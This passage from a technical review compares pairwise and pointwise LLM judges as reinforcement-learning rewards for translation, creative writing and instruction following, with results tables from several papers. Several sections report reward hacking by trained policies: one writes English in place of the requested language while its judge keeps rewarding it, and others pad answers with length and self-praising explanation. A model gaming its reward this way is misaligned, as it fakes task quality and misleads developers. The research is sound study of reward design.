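In one example, a restaurant notice in Chinese states a discount as the share of the price that customers still pay, 75%, so the correct translation is "25% off". DeepSeek-R1 gave both "75% off" and "25% off" 10 out of 10 when it read them separately. When it read them together, it gave "75% off" a 1 and "25% off" a 10. Reading side by side made an error stand out here, whereas in the experiments with planted features it drew the judge towards irrelevant differences.

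Joint grading was also more accurate on a set of difficult sentences with idioms, slang and specialist terms, where the judge had to prefer an expert's translation to one from a weak model. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the expert's translation 51% of the time when it scored the two separately and 89% when it scored them together. Ties counted as errors, so the 51% partly reflects saturated scores rather than a preference for the weak translation.

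Yang and colleagues built two judges from Qwen2.5-7B, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro. One scored each translation separately, and the other graded them jointly. Each judge supplied the rewards for a policy that also started from Qwen2.5-7B and sampled four translations per sentence. The separate judge's rewards rose quickly and levelled off near the maximum early in training, while the joint judge's rewards rose slowly and kept fluctuating.

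A reward near the maximum could mean that the translations had become excellent. To find out, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b grade the final translations, with a human translation for reference:

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Separate scores from a reasoning judge | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
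| Scalar model trained on comparisons | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| CometKiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| Joint grading | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The policy trained on separate scores had started writing in English when the prompt asked for another language, and its judge kept rewarding it. This is clearly reward hacking, regardless of the evaluator's taste. But it exploited one specific flaw in one judge, which a simple language detector could have fixed.

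CometKiwi and BLEURT are translation metrics that score one translation at a time, and neither caused a collapse. BLEURT compares each translation with a human one, which the joint judge didn't have, but CometKiwi doesn't use one either. Pointwise grading therefore doesn't always cause collapse.

Training also rewarded the two judges for different things: the separate judge for matching Gemini's absolute scores, and the joint judge for putting translations in the right order. The scalar model in the table is pointwise too, but it was trained on comparisons and did much less damage.

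When the policy translated without reasoning first, the scalar model was almost as good a reward as joint grading. It produced scores 0.3 points higher from English to Chinese and 0.7 lower on the European languages. This policy had been trained on all the languages before reinforcement learning, whereas the reasoning policy had been trained only on Chinese and English. The extra training may have kept it from drifting into English. Even so, its score for the European languages fell to 7.1 when the separate reasoning judge supplied the reward.

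In Chinese-to-English translation, no policy collapsed, and the better method depended on the grader. Joint grading scored 0.8 points higher than separate scoring when gpt-oss-120b graded the translations, but 1.2 points lower on BLEURT. On the set of idioms and slang, joint grading led by 3 points with gpt-oss-120b as the grader, and the two methods were about level on BLEURT.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that when four translations are graded jointly, the best one can get a high score even if all four are poor.

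### A random group member as the opponent

Comparing rollouts takes less computation when one of them serves as the opponent for all the others. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Writing-Zero* to train Qwen3-32B-Base in creative writing, mostly in Chinese and without supervised fine-tuning first. Their pairwise judge writes criteria suited to the prompt, criticises both answers and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The reward depends only on which score is higher.

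For each prompt, the algorithm picks one rollout at random as the reference and compares the others with it. A rollout that beats the reference gets +1, and one that loses or ties gets −1. The algorithm uses these numbers directly as the advantages, without subtracting a mean or rescaling. A group of 16 rollouts needs about 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

The reference improves along with the policy, but a randomly chosen reference can be unusually good or bad, and then nearly every rollout gets the same reward. The algorithm discards a prompt if its wins and losses are too lopsided, which for 16 rollouts means a split of 13 to 3 or worse.

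The control used ordinary GRPO with a scalar reward model that scored one answer at a time. The paper gives the lengths without a unit. "Self-explanation" is text in which an answer describes how well it meets the request.

| Policy | In-house writing test | WritingBench | Length of answer | Length of self-explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.23 | 6.89 | – | – |
| Scalar reward | 2.83 | 8.87 | 1,872 | 417 |
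| Pairwise reward | 3.84 | 8.29 | 1,292 | 58 |

Self-explanation took up 22% of the average answer under the scalar reward and 4% under the pairwise one. Self-explanation accounts for more than half of the difference in length between the two. Jia and colleagues count both the length and the explanations as reward hacking, and the pairwise policy was clearly better on these measures. Its answers contained less than half as much self-explanation as those of a model the same team had fine-tuned in the usual way, which averaged 125.

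The scalar policy scored highest on WritingBench, but Jia and colleagues disregard that score because the policy had begun to produce gibberish early in training. Their in-house evaluator, a scalar model trained on preferences for the test prompts, gave the policy a low score, and they trust that result instead.

That is reasonable if the answers were unreadable. But the two tests disagreed again when they started from the fine-tuned model, and this time they reported no gibberish. The pairwise reward scored higher on the in-house test, 3.93 to 3.69, and the scalar reward scored higher on WritingBench, 8.77 to 8.68. Human raters compared the two policies on 166 prompts. They preferred the pairwise policy on 28 and the scalar policy on 18, a difference that could easily be chance, and rated the two equal on the other 120.

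The pairwise judge was also less accurate than the scalar model on existing answers, agreeing with 57.5% of human preferences in creative writing, compared with 64.7%. If the pairwise policy really was better, accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to which judge would train the better policy.

### Comparing or reasoning

*Writing-Zero* doesn't show that comparison itself helped, because its two rewards also differed in other ways. The pairwise judge wrote out its reasoning before deciding, while the scalar model returned a number immediately, and the two rewards used different formulas for the advantage. The experiment lacked the natural control, a pointwise judge that reasoned in the same way.

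The runs by Liu and colleagues included that kind of control, and they suggest that reasoning explains the difference, because under both protocols the stronger judge's scores kept rising only when the training judge reasoned. The translation runs are evidence against this, since their pointwise judge reasoned and still caused the worst collapse.

Yang and colleagues' tests of translation judges come closer to separating the two effects. The tests measured how often each judge preferred the expert's translation of the difficult sentences. MT-Ranker and COMET-poly are existing models that take another translation into account but don't write out any reasoning.

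| Judge | Reasons in text | Sees another translation | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate reasoning judge | Yes | No | 38.4% |
| Scalar model trained on comparisons | No | No | 58.8% |
| MT-Ranker | No | Yes | 65.7% |
| COMET-poly | No | Yes | 66.6% |
| Joint reasoning judge | Yes | Yes | 73.9% |

Among judges that didn't reason, those that saw another translation were 7 or 8 points more accurate than those that didn't. Among judges that reasoned, the difference was 35 points. Reasoning seems to have helped only when the judge could compare translations. Some of the 35 points must come from ties, though, because the reasoning judge that scored translations separately gave coarse scores, and each tie counted as an error. MT-Ranker and COMET-poly also differ from the other three judges in how they were trained. Finally, these accuracies were measured on existing translations, and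 *Writing-Zero* gives some reason not to rely on such measurements.

### A pointwise judge that learned from comparisons

IRPM is one of several methods for training a pointwise judge on pairwise preferences. It is based on the idea that a judge may need comparisons only while it is learning to judge. Song and colleagues use a judge that reads one answer, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10.

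Each training example is a pair of answers, one of which people preferred. The judge scores each answer separately, four times. Each score for the preferred answer earns +1 if it is above the rejected answer's average score, and −1 otherwise. Each score for the rejected answer earns +1 if it is below the preferred answer's average score.

Suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, averaging 6.5, and the rejected answer gets 7, 6, 5 and 4, averaging 5.5. The preferred answer's 8, 7 and 6 earn +1 because they are above the rejected answer's average, and its 5 earns −1. The rejected answer's 7 earns −1 because it is above the preferred answer's average, and its other scores earn +1. GRPO then makes the judge more likely to write the critiques and scores that earned +1. If people had called the preferred answer "much better", the method would require an extra point of separation,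 and both 6s would also earn −1.

Song and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge for larger gaps between its scores for the two answers. The judge kept widening the gap even when the scores were already in the right order, and training collapsed.

To compare judges as sources of reward, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on WebInstruct, a set of general questions, and changed only the reward model between runs. They tested the policy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. No other model graded the exam answers, so persuasive writing couldn't raise the policy's score.

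The policy started at 47.9% and reached 54.0% when trained with one score per answer from a 32-billion-parameter IRPM judge. That was better than training with a scalar reward model or with RRM, a pairwise reasoning judge of the same size. Averaging four IRPM scores per answer brought the policy to 56.6%, enough to beat training with RM-R1, another pairwise judge.

The paper also claims that pointwise judging takes less computation than pairwise judging. For eight rollouts, IRPM gives 8 scores, while RRM makes 32 comparisons because it compares each rollout with four others. But averaging four scores per rollout also takes 32 calls, so the version that beat RM-R1 used about as much computation as the pairwise judges, as Song and colleagues say.

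Training with rewards from IRPM, on a quarter of the data and without the correct answers, raised a larger policy, Qwen2.5-14B, from 53.3% to 65.0% on the same exam. Training on the full dataset with the correct answers had given 66.6%, so a pointwise judge can evidently supply a useful reward on questions of this kind.

It is less certain whether pointwise grading works better than pairwise comparison. IRPM was trained on about 21,000 preferences, RM-R1 on 73,000 examples and RRM on 420,000, and the judges didn't all start from the same base model, so differences in their results can't be attributed to the grading method alone.

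Song and colleagues trained a pairwise judge from the same Qwen3-32B model and on the same preferences as IRPM. It averaged 77.7% on two benchmarks for judges, compared with 77.1% for IRPM. The pairwise judge scored higher on RM-Bench (84.3% vs. 79.6%) and lower on JudgeBench (71.1% vs. 74.6%). They don't report training a policy with this matched judge, which would have been the fairest test.

IRPM had fewer ties than many pointwise judges. Its scores tied on 8.2% of benchmark pairs, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5 on Landesberg's pairs, though the two tests used different pairs. Averaging two scores cut ties to 2.3%, and averaging eight cut them to 0.5%, while average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 81.4%. When Landesberg averaged five scores from an ordinary judge, accuracy rose less, by 3 points. Averaging may recover more information from a judge trained to rank answers.

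The result is at least consistent with the mathematics runs, where the tasks also had right answers and the policy hacked a pairwise reward faster than a pointwise one.

### What else differed in each run

| Run | Judges | Evaluator | Winner | Main confound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Tournament-GRPO* | Qwen2.5-72B for every reward | The same model, plus Qwen3-30B after the first epoch | Tournaments; pairwise beat scores after one epoch and tied with GDPO after two | One training run per setting, with ten tournaments to choose from |
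| *GRRM* | Separate and joint reasoning judges of 7 billion parameters | gpt-oss-120b and BLEURT | Joint grading, by a wide margin only when translating out of English | The separate judge accepted English in place of other languages |
| *Writing-Zero* | Pairwise reasoning judge and scalar model | In-house scalar model, WritingBench and human raters | Pairwise in-house, scalar on WritingBench | Only the pairwise judge reasoned in text |
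| *IRPM* | Pointwise reasoning judge, two pairwise ones and a scalar model | Answer key | Pointwise, with four scores per answer needed to beat RM-R1 | Different training data and base models |

The bias that *Peering Through Preferences* found can't easily explain why relative grading did better in translation and writing. In the translation runs, gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's output separately against a human reference. In the writing runs, the in-house evaluator was a scalar model. Evaluators of this kind should, if anything, have favoured the policies trained on separate scores.

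Of the four papers, only *Tournament-GRPO* used the same judge model for both protocols, so it offers the cleanest comparison of pairwise and pointwise rewards. After two epochs, models trained with the pairwise reward and the best pointwise reward differed by 0.14 points, compared with 18.6 points between the best and worst pointwise rewards.

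## What builders choose and the reasons they give

In *Tournament-GRPO*, the win rate and the best pointwise reward trained policies of about the same quality. When the two protocols perform this similarly, a developer can choose between them on other grounds. Teams at Alibaba, Baidu, Meituan and Meta have published designs of both kinds and explained their choices. Their papers are good evidence of what builders do but weaker evidence that the reasons are correct, because few of the teams trained a policy both ways.

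### The cost of judging a group

To score a group of G rollouts, the judge needs G calls. To compare every pair it needs G(G − 1)/2, or twice that if it sees each pair in both orders. With two rollouts, comparison is the cheaper method, at one call against two. With three rollouts the methods are level, and after that comparison quickly becomes more expensive:

| Rollouts | Scores | All pairs, one order | All pairs, both orders |
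| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

Each comparison also takes more compute than a score, because the judge reads two answers and tends to write more about them. *J1* trained judges to reason, and most of its pairwise judges settled at about 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict, while its pointwise judge settled at 300 to 400. At those lengths, a judge writes about 2,800 tokens to score eight rollouts and 14,000 to compare every pair once.

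Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, give this quadratic cost as a reason to score instead of compare. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, also count the linear cost of scoring as an advantage. The arithmetic is right, but it only counts against comparing every pair, and several designs avoid doing that:

| Design | Calls for 8 rollouts | What the reward depends on besides the rollout |
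| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate scores | 8 | How the judge uses its scale |
| One outside reference for all | 8 | How good the reference is |
| One rollout as the opponent for the rest | 7 | Which rollout the algorithm picks |
| A random opponent for each rollout | 8 | Which opponent each rollout draws |
| Knockout tournament | 7 per tournament | The draw |
| All pairs | 28 or 56 | The quality of the whole group |

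Scoring can also lose its efficiency advantage over pairwise comparison if the developer averages several scores to reduce noise and ties. With groups of four rollouts, Hu and colleagues got their best results by averaging four scores per rollout. That takes 16 evaluations per group, while comparing every pair in both orders would take 12.

The judge isn't always a large expense. In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) report paying about $54 per training run for a commercial judge, on top of 192 GPU-hours. They showed the judge each pair in only one order, and using both orders would have added about $54 more.

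### Comparing essays with a reference

Lei and colleagues, who train models to write long articles, chose pairwise comparison because they considered pointwise grades too noisy and too poor at distinguishing between answers. The judge, Qwen-Plus, compares each article with a reference, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. They always show the trained model's article second. They reason that judges tend to favour the first answer, and that this handicap will push the model to write better.

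Keeping the rollout in a fixed position is a reasonable way to save compute, since the position bias largely cancels among rollouts for the same prompt. But if the judge favours the second answer, placing the rollout second would make the reward easier to earn.

Unlike most builders, Lei and colleagues tested their choice of protocol. Starting from a Qwen2.5-7B model already fine-tuned for writing, they trained one policy with pointwise grades and another with comparisons, and measured both on WritingBench:

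| Reward | WritingBench score |
| --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 83.71 |
| Pointwise | 84.50 |
| Pairwise, against a reference from Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |

The pairwise reward produced about four times the gain of the pointwise one. The standard deviations are at most 0.23, but as in *Tournament-GRPO*, they reflect only repeated evaluations of the same policy. The pairwise judge also had the advantage of a good reference article on the same subject, which the pointwise judge lacked. Giving the pointwise judge that article too would have separated the effect of the reference from the effect of picking a winner.

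#### How strong the reference should be

The choice of reference affected the score more than the choice of protocol did. The trained policy scored 86.80 with references written by the starting policy and 86.15 with references from DeepSeek-R1. When Lei and colleagues used the best available reference for every prompt, the trained policy scored 82.51, lower than before training.

They explain that a policy that almost never wins gets too little positive reward to learn from. With a win-or-lose reward, the policy learns nothing from a GRPO group whose rollouts all win or all lose. If each rollout has a 5% chance of beating the reference, all rollouts lose in 66% of groups of eight (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). With a 50% chance, fewer than 1% of groups are all wins or all losses.

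Lei and colleagues also warn that a weak reference soon stops being useful because the policy beats it every time. Their results give little support for this, at least over a run of this length. Self-written references did only 0.18 points worse than those from Qwen-Plus, a difference within the evaluation noise.

The full method uses a ladder of references for each prompt. The starting policy and four stronger models each write an article, and a separate pointwise judge grades all five. Training begins with the lowest-graded article as the opponent. When the policy beats it, the article graded just above it becomes the new opponent. Averaged over three writing benchmarks, the policy scored 82.17 before training, 83.41 after training without a schedule and 84.49 after training with the ladder. Training without a schedule therefore achieved more than half of the full method's gain.

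In the published algorithm, a single win moves the policy up a rung, and the policy never moves back down. A lucky verdict can therefore leave it facing an opponent it can't yet beat. The ladder also makes the average reward a poor measure of progress, because the average can fall as opponents get harder, even if the policy is writing better articles.

The result doesn't seem to depend on a particular judge or training algorithm. The average was 84.30 with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and 84.51 with GRPO in place of PPO.

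### Comparing stories with each other

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference answers. It trains policies to write both long stories and short pieces such as greetings, sampling six answers per prompt. The judge first writes criteria suited to the prompt, then compares each answer with one of the other five, chosen at random. A win earns +2 and a loss −2. This takes six comparisons per prompt, while comparing every pair would take 15.

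The saving adds noise because answers in the same group face different opponents. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best answer has a one in five chance of being paired with the best and losing. The fourth-best has a two in five chance of being paired with one of the two answers below it and winning. Both happen in 8% of groups, and training then rewards the fourth-best answer and penalises the second-best.

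Wei and colleagues argue for pairwise grading because a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference, while relative preferences are closer to human intuition and vary less with the difficulty of the prompt. They also argue that comparison reduces reward hacking, such as padding answers because scoring models often reward wordiness. They report no policy trained with pointwise grades, so these reasons remain untested in their setting.

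Two of the reasons look weak for this particular design. GRPO already subtracts the group mean, which removes most of the effect of prompt difficulty from scores. Comparison alone evidently didn't solve the length problem either, since Wei and colleagues found that their policies still tended to make short pieces too long and long pieces too short, and so added a length penalty.

They have evidence that their judge is accurate. On LitBench, a set of story pairs with known preferences, the 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with the preference 80.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best scoring models trained on comparisons, which grade one story at a time, reached about 78%, less than three points behind the judge. The policies also improved considerably, and the largest rose from 77.1 to 82.4 on WritingBench, but that gain reflects the whole system and can't be attributed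 to the protocol.

### Scoring judges that learn from comparisons

Builders who want pointwise rewards are short of training data because reliable absolute scores are expensive to collect. People and models can label preferences cheaply, so several teams, including IRPM's, have trained judges on pairs and then used them to score single answers.

*PaTaRM* and *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) use the same basic rule as IRPM, comparing each score with the average of the other answer's scores. Hu and colleagues instead reward each score by the fraction of the other answer's scores that it correctly outranks.

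Jiang and colleagues prove that comparing with an average helps. Suppose the judge's scores for the preferred answer are higher by Δ on average, and each score has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. With n scores per answer, the chance that a score falls on the right side of the other answer's average is

Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Δ equals σ, the chance is 76% with one score per answer and 81% with four. It can't exceed 84%, because the individual score is still noisy however many scores the average includes. The judge therefore gets a more reliable signal about which of its scores were good, without anyone labelling a score.

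#### Two judges trained on the same pairs

The J1 team at Meta ran the closest comparison of the protocols at the judging stage. They trained pairwise and pointwise judges from the same Llama models on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs. The pointwise judge scored each answer separately and earned a reward when the better answer got the higher score. The pairwise judge could earn a consistency reward only if it picked the better answer whichever order the answers appeared in.

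The consistency reward made the 8-billion-parameter judge's verdicts depend less on the order of the answers. On PPE Correctness, a set of answer pairs whose correctness can be checked, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. Accuracy in a single order stayed at about 58%.

The researchers conclude that pointwise judges do better, because they were right more often than pairwise judges were right in both orders. This measure treats a tie or a changed verdict as an error. The last column below instead counts it as half right, which is what a developer gets by treating it as a draw:

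| Judge | Right | Tied or changed with order | Accuracy with draws half right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| 70B pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.2% |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

Counted this way, the two protocols perform equally well at both sizes. On JudgeBench, a harder set of pairs, the small pointwise judge led by about three points and the large pairwise judge led by two. So with the same data and base model, the two judges were about equally good at telling better answers from worse ones. The pairwise judge was undecided more often but more accurate when it did decide.

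A developer may not have to choose between pairwise and pointwise grading when training the judge. The ICLR 2026 version of *J1* includes a single 32-billion-parameter judge that was trained on both tasks and beat OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks. According to the paper's conference poster, joint training also outperformed training on either task alone. These tests all measure how well a judge grades existing answers, so they don't show which judge would train the better policy.

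#### How much to reward a wider gap

Jian and colleagues, at Meituan, give the judge a small bonus for confidence. A score on the correct side of the other answer's average score receives a reward of 1.2 if the margin is at most two points and 1.4 if it is larger. When they used a constant reward of 1.3 instead, their 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training. They suggest that the judge had learned shortcuts for producing tiny margins, since any margin received the full reward.

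The IRPM team saw the opposite, a collapse when they rewarded larger gaps. The two results may be compatible, because the PaTaRM bonus stops growing once the gap reaches two points, so it doesn't reward pushing the scores further apart. With so few runs, the collapses might also have had other causes.

As a judge, PaTaRM had mixed results against a Bradley-Terry scoring model trained from the same 8-billion-parameter base on the same data. It scored lower on RewardBench (84.3% vs. 86.3%) and higher on RM-Bench (78.7% vs. 70.3%), which tests whether style misleads the judge. When choosing among eight answers from a small Qwen model, PaTaRM's choices won 20.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 14.7% for the scoring model's choices and 14.2% for random ones. The two judges did equally well when a stronger model wrote the answers.

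Jian and colleagues then used PaTaRM as a GRPO reward. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on IFEval from 40.1% to 49.2%, while Skywork, an existing scoring model, raised it to 46.7%. Both rewards are pointwise, so the gap between them is evidence for using a judge that reasons, but it doesn't show whether pointwise grading works better than pairwise.

The PaTaRM paper gives two reasons besides cost for scoring answers individually. A judge that compares answers can't assess a single one, and turning its verdicts into one reward per answer introduces errors that make training less stable. The paper cites other work for the second reason and reports no training run with a pairwise reward. In its one test of both methods, on RewardBench, the judges did better when simply asked to compare answers, although they had been trained only to score them. The smaller judge reached 87.0% when comparing and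 84.3% when scoring, and the larger reached 89.7% and 87.2%. Some of that gain may come from ties.

#### Fixing the criteria for each prompt

A judge that writes its own criteria may write different ones for each answer, so that one essay loses marks for weak evidence while another gains them for lively prose. GRPO can't subtract this scale drift because it occurs within the group. Hu and colleagues remove it by having the judge write the criteria from the prompt before it sees any answer. The judge then scores each answer against the same list, from 0 to 10 in half points. They also tried steps of 0.1, but the scores often didn't match the evidence the judge had cited.

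They first tested the idea with Qwen3-Max on three benchmarks, which had two, four and six answers per prompt. Fixed criteria beat criteria written for each answer by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points respectively. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, but the widening gap is what one would expect if answers are harder to compare when the criteria change between them.

When a trained 4-billion-parameter judge scored an answer repeatedly using one set of criteria, the variance of its scores was 0.18. When it wrote new criteria each time, the variance was 0.44, so about 59% of the variance came from changing the criteria.

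The real test was in training. Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with their judge, and with a second judge that they had trained in a similar way but that wrote new criteria for each answer. These are the policies' scores on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where the untrained policy scored 14.4:

| Reward | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria written for each answer | 37.6 | 39.9 |
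| Criteria fixed for each prompt | 42.9 | 49.1 |
| Fixed criteria, average of four scores | 48.0 | – |

Fixed criteria did better in both cases, and by more in the larger groups. On Arena-Hard's difficult general prompts, their lead also grew with group size, from 3.4 to 4.7 points. The evaluation has a margin of error of about two points, and each result seems to come from one training run. Arena-Hard compares answers in pairs, so a pointwise reward can evidently train a policy that does well on a pairwise test.

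This experiment supports using fixed criteria, but not pointwise scoring in itself. Hu and colleagues blame pairwise judges for the gap between benchmark accuracy and training results, but they didn't train a policy with a pairwise judge. A pairwise judge can also use criteria fixed for each prompt, as the one in *UniCreative* does.

#### Using the judge's confidence on each criterion

A rubric of yes-or-no criteria produces many ties, because two answers that meet the same number of equally weighted criteria get the same score. Jiang and colleagues replace each yes or no with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". Two answers that each meet three of four criteria would both score 0.75 under yes-or-no grading. If the differences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and −0.6 for one answer and 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and −0.9 for the other, their average scores become 0.5 and 0.2.

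One experiment replaced the probabilities with random ones to check whether these margins carry information. On InfoBench, a set of instructions with detailed requirements, the real margins picked the better answer in 98 of 140 tied pairs, and the random ones did so in 63. On IFBench, another instruction-following set, the real margins picked the better answer in 68 of 115 tied pairs, and the random ones in 67. The random margins also overturned about half of the verdicts that had been right, while the real ones preserved at least 92% of them.

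Jiang and colleagues take this as proof that the margins are meaningful, but random probabilities are an easy control to beat because they scramble every verdict. A fairer one keeps the yes-or-no verdicts and flips a coin only for ties. Their counts imply these accuracies:

| Method | InfoBench | IFBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no verdicts, coin flip for ties | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Probability margins | 83.6% | 70.9% |

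Using margins to reduce ties helped on InfoBench but made almost no difference on IFBench, so a developer would have to measure the effect on their own task.

GRPO training with the pointwise judge raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on IFEval and AlpacaEval from 56.1 to 65.4, while training with the pairwise judge RM-R1 raised it to 63.2. On AlpacaEval alone, the policy trained with RM-R1 had the higher raw win rate, 53.2% against 50.9%. After a correction for length, its win rate fell to 42.7%, while that of the policy trained with the pointwise judge fell to 49.3%. The policy trained with RM-R1 had probably learned to write longer answers. The two judges also differ in training data and in how they reason, so the gap in results may not be due to the choice between pairwise and pointwise grading.

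### Conditions that favour each protocol

Group size matters mainly because larger groups require more pairwise comparisons. Kenton and colleagues used pairs, which needed only one comparison per judging vote. Jia and colleagues used groups of 16 rollouts and compared one rollout with each of the others, rather than comparing all 120 pairs. A developer who wants large groups and a reward that doesn't depend on the choice of opponent has a good reason to score each rollout separately.

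Pairwise comparison suits answers of similar quality when the judge's scores are coarse. *IdeaReward* (2026), a study of judges for research proposals, reports that judges limited to whole-number ratings often gave tied scores on more than 40% to 60% of pairs. GPT-5 had a similar tie rate on Landesberg's pairs, and when its scores tied, its direct comparisons were usually right. But the scoring models trained for *IdeaReward* tied on about 1% of pairs or fewer. A developer who can train a scorer may therefore not need comparisons to avoid ties, though a low tie rate doesn't show that the scorer ranks close answers correctly.

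Scoring suits absolute standards better than comparison does, because the winner of a comparison may still be unacceptable. Wei and colleagues use comparisons but add separate penalties. A long story without a plan loses 5 points, so even if it wins its comparison, it ends up with −3, less than a properly planned story that loses. The reward in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks answers by firm rules and uses finer scores on general principles only to break ties. The rules tied on 41% to 42% of pairs, and the principles favoured the better answer in 58% to 59% of those ties, so most of the reliable information came from the rules.

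Scoring by criterion also shows a developer which requirement an answer failed. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason to collect pointwise labels, and adds that developers can derive a preference between two answers from their scores on the same rubric. That preference reflects only what the rubric covers, so a judge that compares the answers directly may choose differently, and its choice may be better or worse.

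A reference suits pairwise comparison when the policy can beat it fairly often. Lei and colleagues used four strong models to write references and got their worst result when they always chose the best article. A team with only one excellent reference per prompt, such as an expert's essay, might do better to show it to a pointwise judge as a guide to scoring.

Builders who need to compare rewards over time have reason to choose pointwise scoring or comparison against a fixed reference. Hu and colleagues could plot their judge's average score during training next to the policy's benchmark results, which would show if the reward kept rising after quality had stopped improving. Win rates within a group can't show this, so Yang and colleagues relied on an outside benchmark.
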